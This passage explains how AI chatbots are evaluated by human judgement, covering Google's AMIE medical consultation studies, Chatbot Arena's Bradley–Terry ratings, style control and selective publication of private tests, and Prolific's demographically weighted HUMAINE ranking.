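According to the supplement, actors who aren't ill may also experience a consultation differently from patients, and this matters more for some questions than for others. An actor can judge whether the doctor was polite about as well as a patient can, but has no real fear for the doctor to calm, so the rating for putting the patient at ease is less trustworthy. Participants who role-play customers have the same limitation.

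The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, although Tu and colleagues call them lay participants. They may have noticed medical faults that most patients would miss and probably described their symptoms more clearly. The researchers also had language models play patients with different personalities, and AMIE's diagnoses were clearly less accurate when the simulated patient spoke poor English.

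### Text chat and long replies

Doctors rarely interview patients by live text chat. They usually talk to patients, and write mainly about matters such as test results and repeat prescriptions. The doctors in the study had two practice consultations but no real training. Tu and colleagues accept that unfamiliarity with the format may have put the doctors at a disadvantage and that the study doesn't represent normal practice. They chose text because most people use language models that way.

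A later study suggests that the disadvantage was substantial. In a pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), doctors and a newer AMIE saw patient-actors by text, audio or video, and an automated system scored them:

| Score | AMIE, text | Doctors, text | AMIE, audio | Doctors, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 78.3% | 57.5% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
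| Reasoning and diagnosis | 92.5% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

When the doctors could speak, they scored almost as well as AMIE in history-taking, but AMIE still scored higher in diagnosis. Some of the confidence intervals are about 20 points wide. These scores measure medical content rather than bedside manner, though being able to speak probably helps doctors' bedside manner too.

AMIE also wrote significantly more than the doctors did. In the example above, it used about 450 words to the doctor's 210, in fewer messages. Tu and colleagues concede that this could explain part of AMIE's advantage in empathy, because a long, well-organised reply may look as if someone has spent more time on it, and patients are more satisfied when doctors spend more time with them. They didn't test this, but a researcher could do so by limiting AMIE to the length of a typical doctor's reply, though that would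 also cut some explanation that is useful to patients.

The specialists, too, may have been influenced by style. They rated AMIE higher on all five questions about taking the patient's history, yet AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate when it used the doctors' transcripts as when it used its own. By that measure, the doctors had obtained about as much useful information and were weaker only at interpreting it. The specialists may have had good reasons for their ratings, since a thorough history also covers things that don't change the diagnosis. But Tu and colleagues admit that the style of AMIE's replies was easy to recognise, so the specialists could often have guessed which consultations were AMIE's. Tu and colleagues were all employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which paid for the study.

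### What real patients thought

AMIE's next major comparison with doctors also used scenarios. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, AMIE did as well as 21 primary care doctors, and in some respects better, in 100 multi-visit cases. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the paper on that study, says its findings don't suggest AMIE is ready for clinical care and calls for studies with patients.

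*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study run in a Boston clinic from April to November 2025. One hundred patients chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. They then answered the same questions as the actors, but unlike the actors, they knew they were talking to an AI. The analysis covers the 98 patients who later saw a doctor, about 90% of whom completed the questionnaire.

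On every question from the General Medical Council's questionnaire, fewer than 10% of patients gave an unfavourable rating, and most ratings were favourable on all but two questions. Those two were about trust, asking whether AMIE would keep information confidential and whether it was honest and trustworthy, and more patients gave neutral answers to them. On four other questions, including whether the treatment plan was appropriate, over 20% chose "cannot rate" or a similar answer. Brodeur and colleagues explain that these questions fitted the study less well because AMIE was only preparing patients for an appointment.

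Doctors who read the transcripts gave higher ratings than the patients on the questions that both groups answered. Part of this gap may be statistical, because the researchers again took the median of three doctors' ratings for each consultation but had only one patient's rating. If each doctor independently gave a poor rating 10% of the time, the median would be poor in only 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of consultations. A fair comparison would have to use individual doctors' ratings.

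The patients' satisfaction also doesn't measure how good AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were. Patients filled in the questionnaire right after the chat, and the researchers established the final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks after the appointment. AMIE's first suggested diagnosis matched the final one in 55 of 98 cases, and one of its first seven matched in 88. The patients never saw AMIE's treatment plans. Doctors who compared these with the plans of the clinic's own doctors, without knowing who had written them, found AMIE's less practical and less cost-effective.

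Other features of the study may have raised the ratings. A doctor watched every chat by video call, then answered the patient's questions and corrected any errors before the patient filled in the questionnaire. Brodeur and colleagues count three chats in which this doctor added or corrected something. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), an article on the version published in *The Lancet* in October 2026, gives the number as up to six. Few patients needed a correction by either count, but all of them had just had a doctor's full attention. The participants were also volunteers with a laptop or desktop computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual patients.

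Patients' general attitudes towards AI improved after the chat (p < 0.001) and were still better after the appointment. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this was due to AMIE and how much to the attentive doctor or to answering the same questions twice. The lack of a comparison group also weakens the claim in the headline of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The evidence on relationships comes from interviews, in which doctors described patients as better prepared and said it was easier to build rapport. Testing the claim would require randomly assigning some patients to see the doctor without AMIE.

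The interviews help explain the neutral answers on trust. Many of the 20 patients interviewed found AMIE empathetic and human-like, but some worried about what would happen to their data and whether AMIE could handle complex or risky problems. Brodeur and colleagues also cite interviews by Moore and colleagues with patients who had used a chatbot built into their health records. Some trusted it more because it was convenient and didn't judge them. A single question about trust would therefore combine several views into one number, since a patient may be happy to tell a chatbot something embarrassing, doubt that it will stay private, and have no idea whether the diagnosis is right.

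## Chatbot Arena: ranking agents by open public vote

Anyone with a web browser can take part in Chatbot Arena, whereas researchers chose the participants in the studies described so far. A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous language models reply side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left reply, the right reply, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and later votes on the same pair don't count towards the ranking.

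Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, at 1,527 points (Arena, 2026).

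Arena is now a business. According to its *FAQ*, it sells evaluations to companies that develop or use AI. It also runs separate leaderboards for images, web development and agents that carry out tasks. According to its *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 it has also used reward models to rank AI models. Reward models are programs that learn from past votes to predict which reply people would prefer.

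### One strength per agent

Ranking agents by their win rate would be unfair, because an agent that wins 60% of its votes against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Comparing every pair thoroughly is also impractical, because the 427 models make 90,951 pairs, and even nine million votes average only about 100 per pair.

The Bradley–Terry model solves both problems by assuming that each agent has a single strength, a positive number, and that the odds of one agent beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. If A has strength 4 and B has strength 2, A gets two votes for every one that B gets. In general, with strengths a and b:

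probability that A beats B = a / (a + b)

The odds therefore multiply. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A should beat C by four to one.

Suppose the travel company's volunteers compare each pair of its three chatbots 90 times:

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes predicted by strengths 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 62–28 | 60–30 |
| B against C | 62–28 | 60–30 |
| A against C | 70–20 | 72–18 |

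The best-fitting strengths make every agent's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C do this. A should win 60 + 72 = 132 votes and won 62 + 70 = 132, and the totals for B (90) and C (48) match too. If a new chatbot, D, then splits its votes evenly with B, it also gets a strength of 2, and the company can predict that D will win a third of its votes against A without comparing the two.

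Arena publishes these strengths on the scale of the Elo ratings used in chess:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Doubling an agent's strength adds 120 points to its rating. If the company sets C's rating at 1,000, B gets 1,120 and A gets 1,241. An agent with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time, because 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, and an agent with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning.

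Arena originally calculated Elo ratings as chess organisations do, adjusting them after each game. This suits chess players, whose skill changes, but it makes the ratings depend on the order of the games. A fixed language model doesn't change, so it makes more sense to fit all the votes at once. Chiang and colleagues switched to the Bradley–Terry model because it gives better estimates.

The differences near the top of the leaderboard are small. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over second place corresponds to an expected win rate of 51% against that model, and its 34-point lead over fifteenth place corresponds to 55%. The order may also be due to chance. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary, listed Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1,507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,505 ± 4, so their margins of error overlapped. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside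 each rank, which gives the best and worst places that the margins of error allow.

Ratings also don't measure whether users are satisfied. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 between models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among the same voters over time, so newcomers don't explain the trend. Yet in 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed the same. Voters had apparently become more demanding without changing their minds about which model was better, which is good evidence that comparisons are more stable than absolute judgements. Across the whole site, the average model's rating rose by 245 points over the period, but voters rejected both replies about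 as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

### When one strength isn't enough

The Bradley–Terry model uses a single rating scale for all voters and can't represent circular preferences. In the example of the thirty travellers, it would give the three booking chatbots equal ratings, although each group of travellers had a clear favourite.

An agent's strength can also depend on the prompt. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of 585 and 23 points. The overall rating therefore depends on what visitors ask.

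Visitors' prompts change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Models that Arena has retired get no new votes, so their ratings reflect an older mix of prompts. In the paper's simulation of this problem, agent B beats agent D 90% of the time on one kind of task but 20% on another. If D retires while visitors ask only for the first kind, B ends up 382 points ahead. If D had faced equal numbers of both, the lead would have been 35 points. In the real data, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

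The usual margins of error also assume that votes are independent. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, so one person's preference for bullet points, for example, may count hundreds of times. Votes from the same week also resembled each other. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this, the standard error of their main result, which concerns "both are bad" votes rather than ratings, rose from 0.07 to 0.18. This suggests that the margins of error for the ratings may be too narrow as well.

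### Who votes, and on what

LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site, expected in its March 2024 policy that an open platform would attract people who accurately reflect the users of language models. In their paper of the same month, Chiang and colleagues expected mostly hobbyists and researchers. The paper's expectation is more plausible, since few people compare anonymous chatbots unless chatbots interest them. Arena doesn't publish the age or occupation of its voters, so outsiders can't weight the votes to match a population, as HUMAINE did. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a comment from Meta's side that rankings like Arena's often favour uses that ordinary people don't make of Meta's products.

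To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge some of the same battles after looking up the facts. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues call high. But every battle was between GPT-4-Turbo and a much weaker model, so most people would have picked the same winner anyway. Against Llama 2, the voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and one of the students did so 89.4% of the time. If every vote picked a winner, they would agree by chance in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6% of battles, and they actually agreed in 72.8%. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranges from about −0.07 to 0.42 across the four comparisons between voters and students.

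Single votes are therefore very noisy, but a ranking based on thousands of them can still be reliable because errors in both directions cancel out. Voters and students both put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead. Errors that voters share would still bias the ranking. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked false statements, which would favour a model that is wrong but convincing.

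The conversations were also short, averaging 1.3 user messages in the 2024 data. A voter who sends one message can't discover that a booking chatbot forgets the child at the fourth turn. Arena has since begun to include longer conversations. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has turned 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into battles since March 2026 and has counted those votes since May. These battles start with an existing conversation and tend to involve harder prompts. Voters in them favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena now corrects for both biases when it calculates the ratings.

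Some people may vote dishonestly to promote a model. Chiang and colleagues tried to detect abnormal voters by comparing their choices with other people's votes on the same pairs. In a small test at one setting, the method flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, but missed 12 of the 25 abnormal voters. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites several more recent studies that found leaderboards vulnerable to manipulated votes. Models with close scores are the most exposed, because a few votes can change their order.

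### Length and formatting

Voters like long, neatly formatted replies, as Smith and colleagues' comparison of long and short replies would suggest. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. They added style to the Bradley–Terry calculation as if it were another contestant with its own strength. For length alone, the formula is:

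log odds that A wins = (log strength of A − log strength of B) + c × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the combined length makes the difference proportional. An extra 20 tokens count for much more when the replies have 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02). The computer estimates the coefficient c and the strengths together from the votes. LMSYS also included headers, lists and bold text, and rescaled all four measures to make their coefficients comparable.

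Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer has 1.28 times the odds of winning. Between two equally strong agents, the longer reply would get 56% of the votes, the same share as if its agent had a 43-point lead in rating. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

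Arena still uses style control, so its ratings estimate which model would win if the replies had the same length and formatting. People's actual preferences may differ, because they may have good reasons to prefer a longer reply. In LMSYS's example, writing out the steps of a reasoning question makes the answer both longer and better, so the correction may take away credit that the model deserves. LMSYS proposed randomised trials that vary length and formatting directly, to separate the effect of style from that of quality. Voters may also reward flattery, which a count of tokens and headers can't detect.

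### Publishing the best of several scores

Before a company releases a model, it can test different versions on Arena under code names. Arena gives the company the results privately and publishes only the score of the version the company releases. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

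This can inflate scores even when the versions are identical. Suppose a company submits five copies of a chatbot with a true rating of 1,400, and each copy gets 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Each should win 500, but chance typically moves the result by about 16 votes, or 11 points. One possible outcome is:

| Copy | Wins | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 486 | 1,390 |
| 2 | 509 | 1,406 |
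| 3 | 497 | 1,398 |
| 4 | 518 | 1,413 |
| 5 | 491 | 1,394 |

The company releases copy 4 with a rating of 1,413, although it is no better than the others. If the company repeated this many times, the highest rating would exceed the true one by the following average number of points:

| Identical copies | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 13 | 7 |
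| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

An extra 13 points would have lifted the sixth-placed model on the November 2026 leaderboard to third. The inflation shrinks as new votes come in. If copy 4 gets another 1,000 votes after its release, the expected inflation falls by half if Arena pools them with the old votes, and disappears if Arena counts only the new ones.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale without private testing, because the leader of a close race has probably been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that it inflated the top score by more than one percentage point on 7 of 14 benchmarks.

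Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports its results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. In its reply, Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena's estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Arena is therefore right that the gain for identical versions is much smaller than 100 points.

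Singh and colleagues got a less dramatic result on the real site, where they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can benefit from this noise by publishing only the higher score.

The gain is larger when the versions differ. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059. Part of such a gap may be a real improvement, and Arena welcomes testing that helps companies find their best model. This is reasonable as long as the voters want what the model's users want. Otherwise, a company that repeatedly picks the voters' favourite may end up with a model that suits Arena's voters better than its own customers.

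Private tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. To measure the effect of training on such data, they trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on a set of Arena prompts, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena pointed out that an AI judge had picked the winners on a fixed set of 500 prompts. The experiment therefore does not show how much a model's rating from real voters would rise.

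Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer may test several versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It stressed that it publishes only the score of the released model. Willison was disappointed that this answer doesn't address the main complaint, that companies can try dozens of versions and hide all but the best score. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena earns money from the companies it ranks.

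### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, after testing the 27 private versions. The published model took second place, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. This model was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the Maverick that people could download. Anyone who chose Maverick for its rank therefore got a model that the voters hadn't judged.

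In November 2026 the downloadable Maverick ranked 260th. Much of that is due to newer models, but GPT-4o from May 2024, almost a year older than Maverick, ranked 236th.

Arena has done more about swapped models than about selective publication. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a leaderboard score before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Scores from private tests remain "preliminary" until enough votes have come in after the release, which reduces the inflation from picking the best version.

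Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the scores of all private versions and to limit each company to a fixed number, such as three at a time. Under the current policy, companies can still test as many versions as Arena has capacity for and see the results privately, and they don't have to disclose how many they tried.

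## HUMAINE: from comparisons by 23,000 people to a ranking

Arena doesn't publish who its voters are. Prolific recruits people for paid studies and sells researchers and AI developers access to them. It has demographic information about its participants and used it to build a ranking called HUMAINE. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who all work for Prolific, describe the method and first results in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The results come from 23,404 people in the US and UK who compared 28 language models.

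The researchers recruited people from 22 groups, ten in the US and twelve in the UK. The groups divide each country by age (18–34, 35–54, and 55 or over), by ethnicity (four groups in each country) and by politics (three groups in the US, five in the UK). The groups overlap, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. Participants earned £9 an hour, and the task typically took about 15 minutes.

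Prolific has a commercial interest in the result. Sinha (2025), in a post on the company's year, counts leading AI laboratories among its customers. Prolific's *Specialist clinical judgment for healthcare AI evaluation* lists a safety report on Google's Gemini 3 Pro among examples of how AI teams use the company, and Google's models top the ranking. Participants voted without knowing which model was which, so favouritism would have been difficult at that stage. Petrova and colleagues also released the votes, so outsiders can recalculate the ranking. But outsiders can't check what people were reacting to, because Prolific keeps the conversations private so that developers can't tune their models to them, according to its *The State of HUMAINE* (data up to June 2026).

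### Every message goes to both agents

Participants could talk about anything relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. They typed each message into a single box, which sent it to two anonymous agents, and the replies appeared side by side. They had to complete at least three turns before voting, and the median was six. Petrova and colleagues seem to count a question and its answer as one turn, so participants probably had to send at least three messages.

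Participants then said which agent was better, or chose a tie, on five questions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, trust and safety, and the overall winner.

The first four questions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans each did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or choosing a gift, with six different models. They rated each experience on 30 scales. When the researchers ran a factor analysis on the ratings, four factors worked best. Using three or five produced impossible results, with a rating sharing more than 100% of its variance with the others.

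The four groups of ratings had alphas between 0.89 and 0.97. These alphas are for scales of six to eight items each, but the main study uses a single question per quality, so they are not evidence that the single questions are reliable.

Sending identical messages keeps the comparison controlled because both agents face the same requests. If one agent gave a short factual answer and the other a long tutorial, a participant holding separate conversations would ask different follow-up questions, and after a few turns the agents would be doing different tasks. One might then lose only because its conversation had become harder. Each agent also continues from its own earlier replies, so faults can build up, which they couldn't in Smith and colleagues' method of comparing replies.

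The drawback is that a follow-up message can't always suit both replies. Suppose a woman asks for a weekend in Lisbon. Agent A proposes flights and a hotel, while agent B asks which airport she would like to leave from. She would naturally answer A with "Is there a later flight home?" and B with "Gatwick". She can write "From Gatwick, and with a later flight home", but she wouldn't have written that to either agent alone. She may also answer A and ignore B's question, which makes B's next reply worse because B still doesn't have the airport.

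This could put agents that ask clarifying questions at a disadvantage, even though users sometimes want such questions. It is a particular problem for the question on fluidity, which covers how well an agent responds to the user's input. Petrova and colleagues don't test how much the design affects the ranking. They could do so by having some participants hold two separate conversations, in random order, and checking whether the same agents win.

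Participants saw the replies as they arrived, so speed could also influence their votes. Prolific quotes one participant who complained of an agent "sending one word at a time… VERY slow". The researchers accessed all the models through an intermediary service with default settings, so the speed and the answers may differ from those in the companies' own apps.

### Choosing pairs and catching low effort

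Twenty-eight agents make 378 pairs. The study has 23,978 comparisons with five answers each, or 119,890 answers in total. Spread evenly, that would be about 63 comparisons per pair. Petrova and colleagues instead chose the pairs with an algorithm based on TrueSkill, a rating system from video games. The algorithm estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, updates both after every vote, and favours pairs whose result is hardest to predict.

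Votes on evenly matched agents are more informative. If agent A wins with probability p, the information a vote gives about the gap in skill is proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for an even match, but only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a match that A wins 90% of the time. The researchers would need almost three times as many votes on the uneven match to measure the gap equally precisely. But adaptive pairing makes raw win rates misleading, because strong agents mostly meet other strong agents.

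The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to check messages for low effort as participants sent them. The checks covered single-word messages, repeated pasting, jumps between unrelated topics and attempts to game the system. Participants got feedback first, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample.

The check covers only how people chat, so someone who writes sensible messages and then votes by clicking "A" five times passes it. A comparison with an obvious winner, like the one in *ACUTE-EVAL*, would have tested the votes too. The warnings may also make conversations slightly less natural, since people do send chatbots one-word messages when one word is enough.

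### From votes to skill

The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so Petrova and colleagues use an extension that does, the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, and add adjustments for demographic groups. They fit all the votes together and estimate a separate set of numbers for each of the five questions.

The calculation starts with a baseline skill for each agent, set so that the average is 0. If A has a skill of 0.3 and B has 0.1, A's advantage is 0.2. That corresponds to a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale.

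The next step adjusts this advantage for the person voting. Each agent has an adjustment for each group, which is positive if the group likes the agent more than other people do:

advantage = (skill of A − skill of B) + 0.58 × (sum of A's adjustments − sum of B's adjustments)

The 0.58 is 1/√3, which keeps the combined effect of age, ethnicity and politics on the same scale as the effect of one of them. Suppose the voter is a white 60-year-old who supports Labour. A's adjustments for these three groups add up to −0.12 and B's to 0.14. A's advantage with this voter is then 0.2 + 0.58 × (−0.12 − 0.14) = 0.05, which is close to an even match.

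These adjustments are hard to estimate because each group made only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, and an agent appeared in about 130 to 190 of them on average. With 150 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 8 percentage points either way. Many of the differences between separate group rankings would therefore be noise, but a ranking that ignored the groups would miss the real differences.

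Partial pooling is a compromise. It pulls each group's adjustment towards zero, and pulls harder when the group has little data or when groups of that kind seem to differ little. In a simple version, the share of the raw adjustment that survives is:

share kept = (typical size of adjustments)² / ((typical size of adjustments)² + (standard error)²)

Suppose adjustments for age are typically about 0.1, and the votes of young Americans alone suggest an adjustment of 0.3 for some agent. If the standard error is 0.1, the adjustment is halved to 0.15. If it is 0.2, the adjustment is reduced to a fifth, or 0.06. HUMAINE's software estimates everything at once instead of using this formula, but follows the same principle. It also estimates the typical size from the votes. Before seeing the votes, the researchers assumed a value averaging 1/12, or about 0.08, so the model treats groups as fairly similar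 unless the votes show otherwise.

Many participants also seem to have had no usable label for at least one of age, ethnicity and politics. If every comparison had counted towards one group of each kind, the 22 groups would average about 3,270 comparisons, but the largest has only 2,636. The model sets the adjustment for a missing label to zero.

The model also makes the simplifying assumption that the adjustments add up, so that being over 55 changes a Democrat's preferences in the same way as a Republican's. The researchers checked this using tie rates, and found that particular combinations of groups accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the two characteristics combined. The largest deviation, 8.5 points, was for a combination of politics and ethnicity in the UK. But some of these groups were tiny. Only 26 comparisons came from Black supporters of Reform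 UK, and with so few, chance alone typically moves a tie rate of 10% by about 6 points. Tie rates are also an indirect test, because two groups can tie equally often and still prefer different agents.

### Making room for ties

The model turns an advantage into three probabilities:

- A wins: e^advantage / Z
- tie: tie parameter / Z
- B wins: e^(−advantage) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. The tie parameter is the same for all pairs of agents but differs between the five questions. For two equally good agents, the chance of a tie is the tie parameter divided by the sum of the tie parameter and 2. A parameter of 0.222 therefore gives 10% ties, the rate Petrova and colleagues report for the overall winner, and 3.714 gives 65%, the rate they report for trust and safety.

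With an advantage of 0.2, the numerators for a win by A and a win by B are 1.221 and 0.819. With the lower tie parameter, Z is 1.221 + 0.819 + 0.222 = 2.262, so A wins 1.221 / 2.262 = 54% of the time. The table shows the results for both tie parameters.

| | Tie parameter 0.222 | Tie parameter 3.714 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 54% | 21% |
| Tie | 10% | 65% |
| B wins | 36% | 14% |
| A's expected points | 0.589 | 0.535 |

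A wins 60% of the decided votes in both cases. Ties don't change which agent is ahead, but they leave fewer decided votes to determine which one that is.

In the last row, a win counts as one point and a tie as half a point. HUMAINE scores each agent by adding up its expected points against all the others. With 28 agents, the maximum is 27 and the average is 13.5. An agent with an advantage of 0.2 over every opponent would score 15.9 on the overall question but only 14.4 on trust and safety, so scores on different questions aren't comparable. Scores from different dates aren't comparable either, because the maximum rises with each new agent.

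### Weighting to the population

The researchers recruited similar numbers of people from each group, so Black and Asian Britons make up a far larger share of the sample than of the UK population. To correct for this, they weight each agent's adjustments by the groups' shares of the population before calculating the scores.

Suppose an agent with a skill of 0.2 has adjustments of 0.15 among people under 35, 0 in the middle group and −0.15 among people aged 55 or over. In a sample split equally among the three groups, the adjustments cancel out. If the population is 30% young, 30% middle-aged and 40% older, the weighted adjustment is 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.15 = −0.015. Multiplying this by 0.58 gives about −0.009, which lowers the agent's skill from 0.2 to 0.191. Weighting changes little when groups differ modestly, but it can matter when a large group has strong preferences of its own.

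Petrova and colleagues say the weights come from census data. Neither country's census records party preference, so the political weights must come from another source.

Weighting also can't correct for how participants differ from other people in the same group. For example, a 70-year-old who signs up for paid online studies is probably more comfortable with computers than most 70-year-olds. The researchers didn't weight for gender, education or income, and acknowledge that these may matter. Still, HUMAINE's participants probably represent the public much better than Arena's voters do.

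### Gemini first, then newer Geminis

In the paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. The software produces many plausible sets of skills, and Gemini was the best agent in 95.6% of them. This figure is the probability that Gemini was the overall favourite, if the statistical model's assumptions hold, not the share of people who preferred it. DeepSeek's V3 came second, followed by a group with overlapping margins of error that included Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

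The ranking depended on the question. Grok 3 was second for task performance but eighth for both communication style and fluidity. Magistral was second for fluidity, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust and safety. The paper contradicts itself about which model came first, stating in one place that Gemini led on every question and in another that DeepSeek led on communication style.

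All of these are models from 2025 or earlier. By June 2026 the ranking had 51 models, and the top six on the overall question were:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview)
2. Gemini 3.5 Flash
3. Gemini 3 Pro (preview)
4. Claude Fable 5
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro
6. Grok 4.20 (beta)

For this version, Prolific reports 116,536 conversations, or about 58,000 comparisons, from 23,707 people. The number of comparisons has more than doubled since the paper, but the number of people has risen by only 303. Either most of the new votes came from people who had already taken part, or Prolific changed how it counts them. Returning participants aren't a serious problem if they judge different pairs each time, but the statistical model has no term for individual people, so the margins of error may be slightly too narrow.

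In July, Prolific added OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, bringing the total to 54. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that the top of the ranking didn't change. Terra entered in 27th place, Luna in 36th and Sol in 38th, all behind OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 Chat in 11th. More than 2,000 people had compared the new models within a day of their release.

Each new model had about 1,100 comparisons, so the margin of error on its average win rate is about 3 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one, but not 27th place from 24th, so Bhatia places Terra "somewhere in the twenties". Bhatia calls Terra's estimated 52% win rate against Claude Opus 4.8 a narrow edge, but a lead that small could easily be due to sampling error.

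These models ranked low despite having done very well on tests of coding and security. Bhatia's main explanation is that participants rarely asked for help with either. About half of the conversations classified in June were requests for information, and fewer than 3% were for technical help. Both agents can usually answer an everyday question, so about 40% of the votes on task performance are ties, and people decide on other grounds, such as style. This explanation is plausible and fits Terra's results, since it ranked 14th for task performance but only 29th for style. A software company choosing a coding assistant would learn little from HUMAINE's overall ranking.

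### Why trust and safety usually ends in a tie

In the paper, the tie rates for the five questions were:

| Question | Ties |
|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
| Task performance and reasoning | 32% to 39%, depending on age |
| Interaction fluidity | between task performance and style |
| Communication style | 17% to 20%, depending on age |
| Overall winner | 10% |

At these rates, the study has about 21,600 decided votes on the overall winner but only 8,400 on trust and safety. Adaptive pairing favours close matches, but this explains very little of the difference. With a tie parameter of 3.714, even an agent that wins 73% of the decided votes would tie 62% of the time.

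One possible explanation is that the agents are about equally safe. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the post that introduced the ranking, suggests that the best models may have reached a similar standard. Bhatia also notes that most match-ups on this question come out close to 50%. But this is weak evidence, because each tie counts as half a point for both sides. A question with 65% ties will therefore produce results near 50% even if one agent wins most of the decided votes.

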